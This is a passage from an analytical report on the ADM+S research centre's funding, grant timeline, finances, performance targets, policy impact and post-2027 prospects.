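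Google's position is different because the Centre studies its products. Google Australia has been a partner since the founding, and the Centre has run a search engine project called the Australian Search Experience. On his website, snurb.info, chief investigator Axel Bruns describes a 2024 conference paper that built on this project to look for signs of polarisation in Google News recommendations. In 2025 Google's Research Scholar Program also made an award to two individuals at the Centre, Danula Hettiachchi of RMIT and Kacper Sokol, an affiliate in Zurich, for work on how people misunderstand explanations of AI systems.

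The worry in both cases is about incentives, and it applies even if neither company has altered a result. Researchers who hope to renew a grant or need a company's cooperation may choose gentler questions or soften an awkward finding. They may do this without anyone asking, which makes it hard for an outsider to detect.

Cash from all partner organisations made up about 9% of the Centre's cash income in both 2023 and 2025. This limits the concern somewhat, because Telstra and Google could not have been paying for much of the Centre as a whole in those years. But an average across the Centre is of little use in judging a project that depends on one company. The accounts also combine all the partners into a single figure, so they don't show what Google contributes.

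The Centre's structure gives it some protection from funders' influence. An executive committee of its own researchers, students and staff oversees projects and budgets, while its outside board advises. ADM+S discloses that Telstra funds the project, so readers can take that into account. The Centre's partners also include organisations with reason to object to a report that was too lenient, such as ACCAN and AlgorithmWatch, a German group that scrutinises automated systems.

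According to the Centre's financial statements, the chief operating officer prepares consolidated accounts for Thomas to review, and the Centre reports each year to the ARC and to the partners that provide money. These checks help to show that the Centre spent Telstra's money on the right project, but not whether the research was independent. Judging that would require the terms of the funding agreement, especially whether Telstra can see drafts or delay publication.

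## Why the grant runs from August 2020 to August 2027

The Australian Research Council (ARC) originally set the grant to run from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026. The ARC's main entry for the grant in the federal grants register now gives the term as 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. The change moved both dates nearly eight months later, so the grant still lasts exactly seven years.

The Centre says it formally began operating on 28 August 2020, the day after the new term began. Its home page still gives the old dates, 2020 to 2026, while UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society* gives 2027 as the end of the funding, which matches the register.

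### The late start

Neither the ARC nor the Centre seems to have explained the delay publicly. In its 2023 accounts, ADM+S mentions only a "late commencement in Q4 of its first year". But 28 August is in the third quarter, so perhaps serious hiring and spending began only in October.

The most likely cause of the later start is paperwork. Under the Australian Research Council's guidelines for the 2026 round, a centre normally can't start work until its host has signed agreements with every participating university and partner. Until then, the host can spend no more than $100,000 of the grant on setting up. If a similar rule applied in 2020, RMIT had only 12 weeks between the public announcement and the original start date to sign agreements with about 30 organisations. The membership was also still changing, since a ninth university joined sometime before the end of 2020.

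The pandemic probably made the delay longer, but it can't have caused RMIT to miss the January date, because Australia confirmed its first case of COVID-19 later that month. The summary of 2020 in the ADM+S Centre's *Annual Reports* mentions disruption from the pandemic, but doesn't connect it with the start date.

The ARC has recorded three variations, or formal changes to the grant, dated 8 September 2020, 27 July 2021 and 14 October 2021. The first probably moved the dates, since it came 12 days after the new term began and the entry for the second already shows the new term. The second entry also shows a higher, tax-inclusive value. The third may have reversed that increase, because the main entry shows the original award. The register listed no fourth variation as of 2024, and in its later plans the Centre still assumes that it will close in 2027.

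The ARC officially launched the Centre on 7 December 2021, more than 15 months after it opened. Dela Cruz (2022), in *2021 Annual Report Published*, describes a reception in Melbourne and smaller events in Sydney and Brisbane. Dela Cruz also reports that the Centre had already spent 2021 recruiting staff and students, starting projects and setting up offices at its universities.

### The money held for 2027

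Because the Centre was not operating for most of 2020, it had nearly $2.9 million left over from that year, which it set aside for 2027. This makes sense if the ARC kept to its original plan of funding the seven calendar years from 2020 to 2026. The Centre would then receive nothing from the ARC in 2027, but would still have to pay its staff until late August.

On its own, the $2.9 million would last four and a half months at the Centre's 2025 spending rate of about $645,000 a month, but the Centre will be open for almost eight months of 2027. It has since built up a larger carry-forward, which is money left unspent at the end of one year that it can use in the next.

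| End of year | Carry-forward |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $8,593,273 |
| 2023 | $8,719,095 |
| 2024 | $10,353,628 |
| 2025 | $9,891,609 |

At the end of 2025, the Centre had almost 20 months left but enough money for just over 15 at that year's rate of spending. Twenty months would cost about $12.9 million, $3 million more than it had. The ARC alone paid $5.5 million in 2025, so the Centre is unlikely to run short.

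The Centre may instead have money left over at the closing date. If its cash income in 2026 matched that of 2025, it would have about $17.2 million for the whole period. At its 2025 rate of spending, it would finish with more than $4 million, and it would have to spend a third faster to use it all. Some of this surplus isn't spare, though. The balance at the end of 2023 included part of Telstra's payment for Mapping the Digital Gap, a project in remote Indigenous communities that is due to continue until 2028. The accounts don't show how much of the current balance is for that project.

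### Two phases and a review

The Centre divided its research into two phases, from 2021 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2027. The team had planned the Centre in 2018 and 2019, several years before ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, images and other material) a mass-market product. The second phase gave the Centre a chance to change direction.

The Centre launched nine "signature projects" in 2024 to bring its social and technical researchers together on shared problems. The projects cover subjects such as generative AI, authenticity, sustainability and cultural diversity. The Centre says the new research will use synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones) to predict the results of policies. It will also map the environmental effects of automated systems.

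ADM+S reached the midpoint of its seven-year life in February 2024. It described itself as "now at the midpoint" when it announced its 2024 annual report in August 2025, five years after it began.

The ARC also carried out a mid-term review, which the Centre planned to complete in 2024 before acting on the recommendations. In its activity plan for 2026, the Centre says it will continue to carry out the "agreed actions", with "a strong focus on international impact and engagement". The reviewers presumably wanted more international work, but neither their recommendations nor the Centre's full response appears to be public. In the same plan, the Centre proposes closer work with a new partner, the Bristol Digital Futures Institute in England, but doesn't describe this as a response to the review. The ARC's 2025 payment was about what one would expect from the original award and indexation, so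 the review doesn't seem to have reduced the Centre's funding.

The Centre also went from nine universities to eight between 2023 and 2025. Western Sydney University still had a staff member on the Centre's 2023 membership list but is missing from the list of universities in the 2025 report, and the Centre gives no reason. Heather Horst, who had been Western Sydney's chief investigator, was still on the executive committee in 2025 and still helped to run the training committee. She may have moved to another member university, leaving Western Sydney without a senior researcher in the Centre, but this is a guess.

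### Results against the Centre's own targets

The Centre's 2025 report has 49 numerical measures with targets. The Centre exceeded 39 of the targets, met seven exactly and missed three, although it says it exceeded all but three. In 2023 it missed nine.

Part of the improvement came from changes to the targets. The Centre had planned to update them for the second phase, and by 2025 it had lowered several of the targets it missed in 2023. The table compares 2023 and 2025 figures for some of the measures it missed in 2023.

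| Measure | 2023 target | 2023 result | 2025 target | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference publications | 75 | 43 | 50 | 51 |
| Book chapters | 25 | 21 | 20 | 23 |
| New PhD students | 35 | 25 | 14 | 22 |
| Website visits | 45,000 | 22,684 | 30,000 | 53,630 |
| Cross-node publications | 70 | 53 | 110 | 63 |
| Postgraduate completions | 20 | 14 | 100 | 56 |
| Indigenous pre-doctoral appointments | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

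The 2025 results for conference papers, book chapters and new PhD students would all have fallen short of the 2023 targets. Some of this has a reasonable explanation. For example, a centre that closes in 2027 shouldn't be taking on 35 new doctoral students in 2025. The Centre also raised other targets, including the one for journal articles, from 75 to 125.

The shortfall in postgraduate completions is the most serious of the three in 2025. The report says its targets are not cumulative, but the 56 completions and the target of 100 only make sense as running totals, because the Centre was supervising just 108 PhD students that year. The Centre says it is "on track" for a final total of 150, but reaching that by August 2027 would require another 94 completions in 20 months, equal to 87% of the PhD students it then had. Some of those students joined for the second phase, which began recruiting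 around mid-2024, and a doctorate usually takes three or four years. The Centre may well reach 150 eventually, but many of the students will probably finish after it closes. It had already said in 2023 that slow recruitment was delaying some completions.

The Centre also missed its target of three Indigenous pre-doctoral appointments, making none in either 2023 or 2025. It promised after the 2023 miss to put more resources into promoting these opportunities. In response to the 2025 miss, it pointed to a wider recruitment drive for Indigenous researchers and a new Indigenous project manager for its work on digital inclusion. Those jobs don't fill the training gap that the target was meant to address, though they may do more for the projects than three student places would.

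The third target the Centre missed was for cross-node publications, which have authors from more than one of its universities. The number fell from 93 in 2024 to 63 in 2025. The Centre argued that collaboration had become stronger because the share of such publications had risen from 18% (93 of 518) to 50% (63 of 125). But the 125 includes only journal articles. The Centre produced 211 publications in 2025 when books, chapters and conference papers are included, which makes the share 30%. The 518 for 2024 probably covers an even wider range of outputs. The share in 2023, counted in the same way as the 211, was 27%, so collaboration has increased only slightly.

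### Whether automated systems became more responsible

Most of the 49 measures count the Centre's outputs or participants. These counts help check whether the Centre is active, but they are weak evidence that it has made automated systems more responsible.

The Centre's reported figures include work it can't have caused. It reported 117 publications for 2020, when it had been open for only four months. Academic papers usually take longer than that to write, review and publish, so much of this research must have begun before the Centre existed. Some targets are also too low to be informative. In 2025 the Centre aimed to have 20 undergraduates in related courses and reported 1,320.

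A larger problem is that a government can receive plenty of good research and still run a bad system. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties were about to resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The responsible department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions. Social services is one of the Centre's four focus areas. In 2025, the Centre held a special year of events on the subject and met its target of ten submissions to major inquiries. The Centre has no power over the department, so the example does not mean that its research was poor, but it does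 show that totals such as the number of submissions are a poor measure of the systems themselves.

Some better evidence comes from the Centre's research that public bodies have used. Perhaps the best example is a study with the New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the state's public agencies. Researchers found more than 270 automated systems across state and local government. A Senate committee later drew on what appears to be the resulting report. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, the committee's chapter on automated decision-making, cites a 2024 finding that such systems operate in "every NSW state government portfolio". The committee thought the findings probably applied broadly to other Australian governments. Regulators need to know which systems exist before they can check them, though an inventory alone doesn't make any system fairer.

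Another example is the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which measures how well people can get online and use the internet. In 2025 the Australian Bureau of Statistics added it to its key indicators of digital preparedness and economic resilience, according to the ADM+S Centre's *ADM+S 2025 Annual Report highlights growing impact of AI and ADM research* (2026). This use of the research will probably last, though the index concerns internet access more than automated decisions. The Centre's Australian Ad Observatory, which is closer to that subject, collects the online advertisements people see, including scams and illegal gambling promotions, which regulators would otherwise struggle to observe.

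The Centre also counts citations in policy papers, which fell from 50 in 2023 to 31 in 2025, still one above the target. A citation shows that an official or adviser found the work useful enough to mention. The strongest evidence would be an agency or company changing or withdrawing a system because of the research, preferably with figures on errors or complaints before and after. In a project planned for 2026, the Centre and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation intend to develop a news recommendation algorithm for ABC News. Comparing its effects with those of the existing system could eventually provide similar evidence.

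### After August 2027

The activity plan for 2026 makes "legacy planning" a priority so that people continue to use the research after the grant ends, but it gives few details. The clearest part of the legacy is the Australian Internet Observatory, which has its own funding.

The staff's position is less certain. The guidelines for the 2026 round don't allow a centre to use its grant for the salaries of its director and chief investigators, who normally already have university jobs. If the Centre's own terms are similar, its closure would mostly threaten the jobs of the postdoctoral researchers and professional staff whom the grant does pay.

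Those guidelines describe no process for renewing a grant, so a team that wants another seven years has to enter a new competition. A later round can fund the same subject again. The 2020 round funded a centre on peptides and proteins, and the 2026 round funded another, led by a different university.

The 2026 round did not produce a successor to ADM+S. The Australian Research Council (ARC) lists eight new centres in its table of decisions, which the minister approved on 5 December 2025 and announced four days later. The nearest in subject is Curtin University's centre on "quality work in a digital age", which received $34.8 million. According to the ARC's report on the round, RMIT submitted one expression of interest and was not shortlisted. The ARC doesn't give the bid's subject, so it may have had nothing to do with automated decision-making. Two full applications were in language, communication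 and culture, the field under which the ARC had classified ADM+S, but neither won.

The scheme is now paused, so there is no later round to enter. The Centre itself could stay open only by moving its end date again and carrying over unspent money. The 2026 guidelines allow both with the ARC's approval, so a short extension is plausible if the Centre's agreement has similar terms.

Neither the Centre nor the ARC appears to have announced one. The Centre was still publishing new research in October 2026, when *Knowing when and when not to use AI* (Nickels, 2026) reported the results of a 25-person community panel. Its members said AI was becoming hard to avoid, and that being able to question it and decide when to use it mattered more than knowing how it works.
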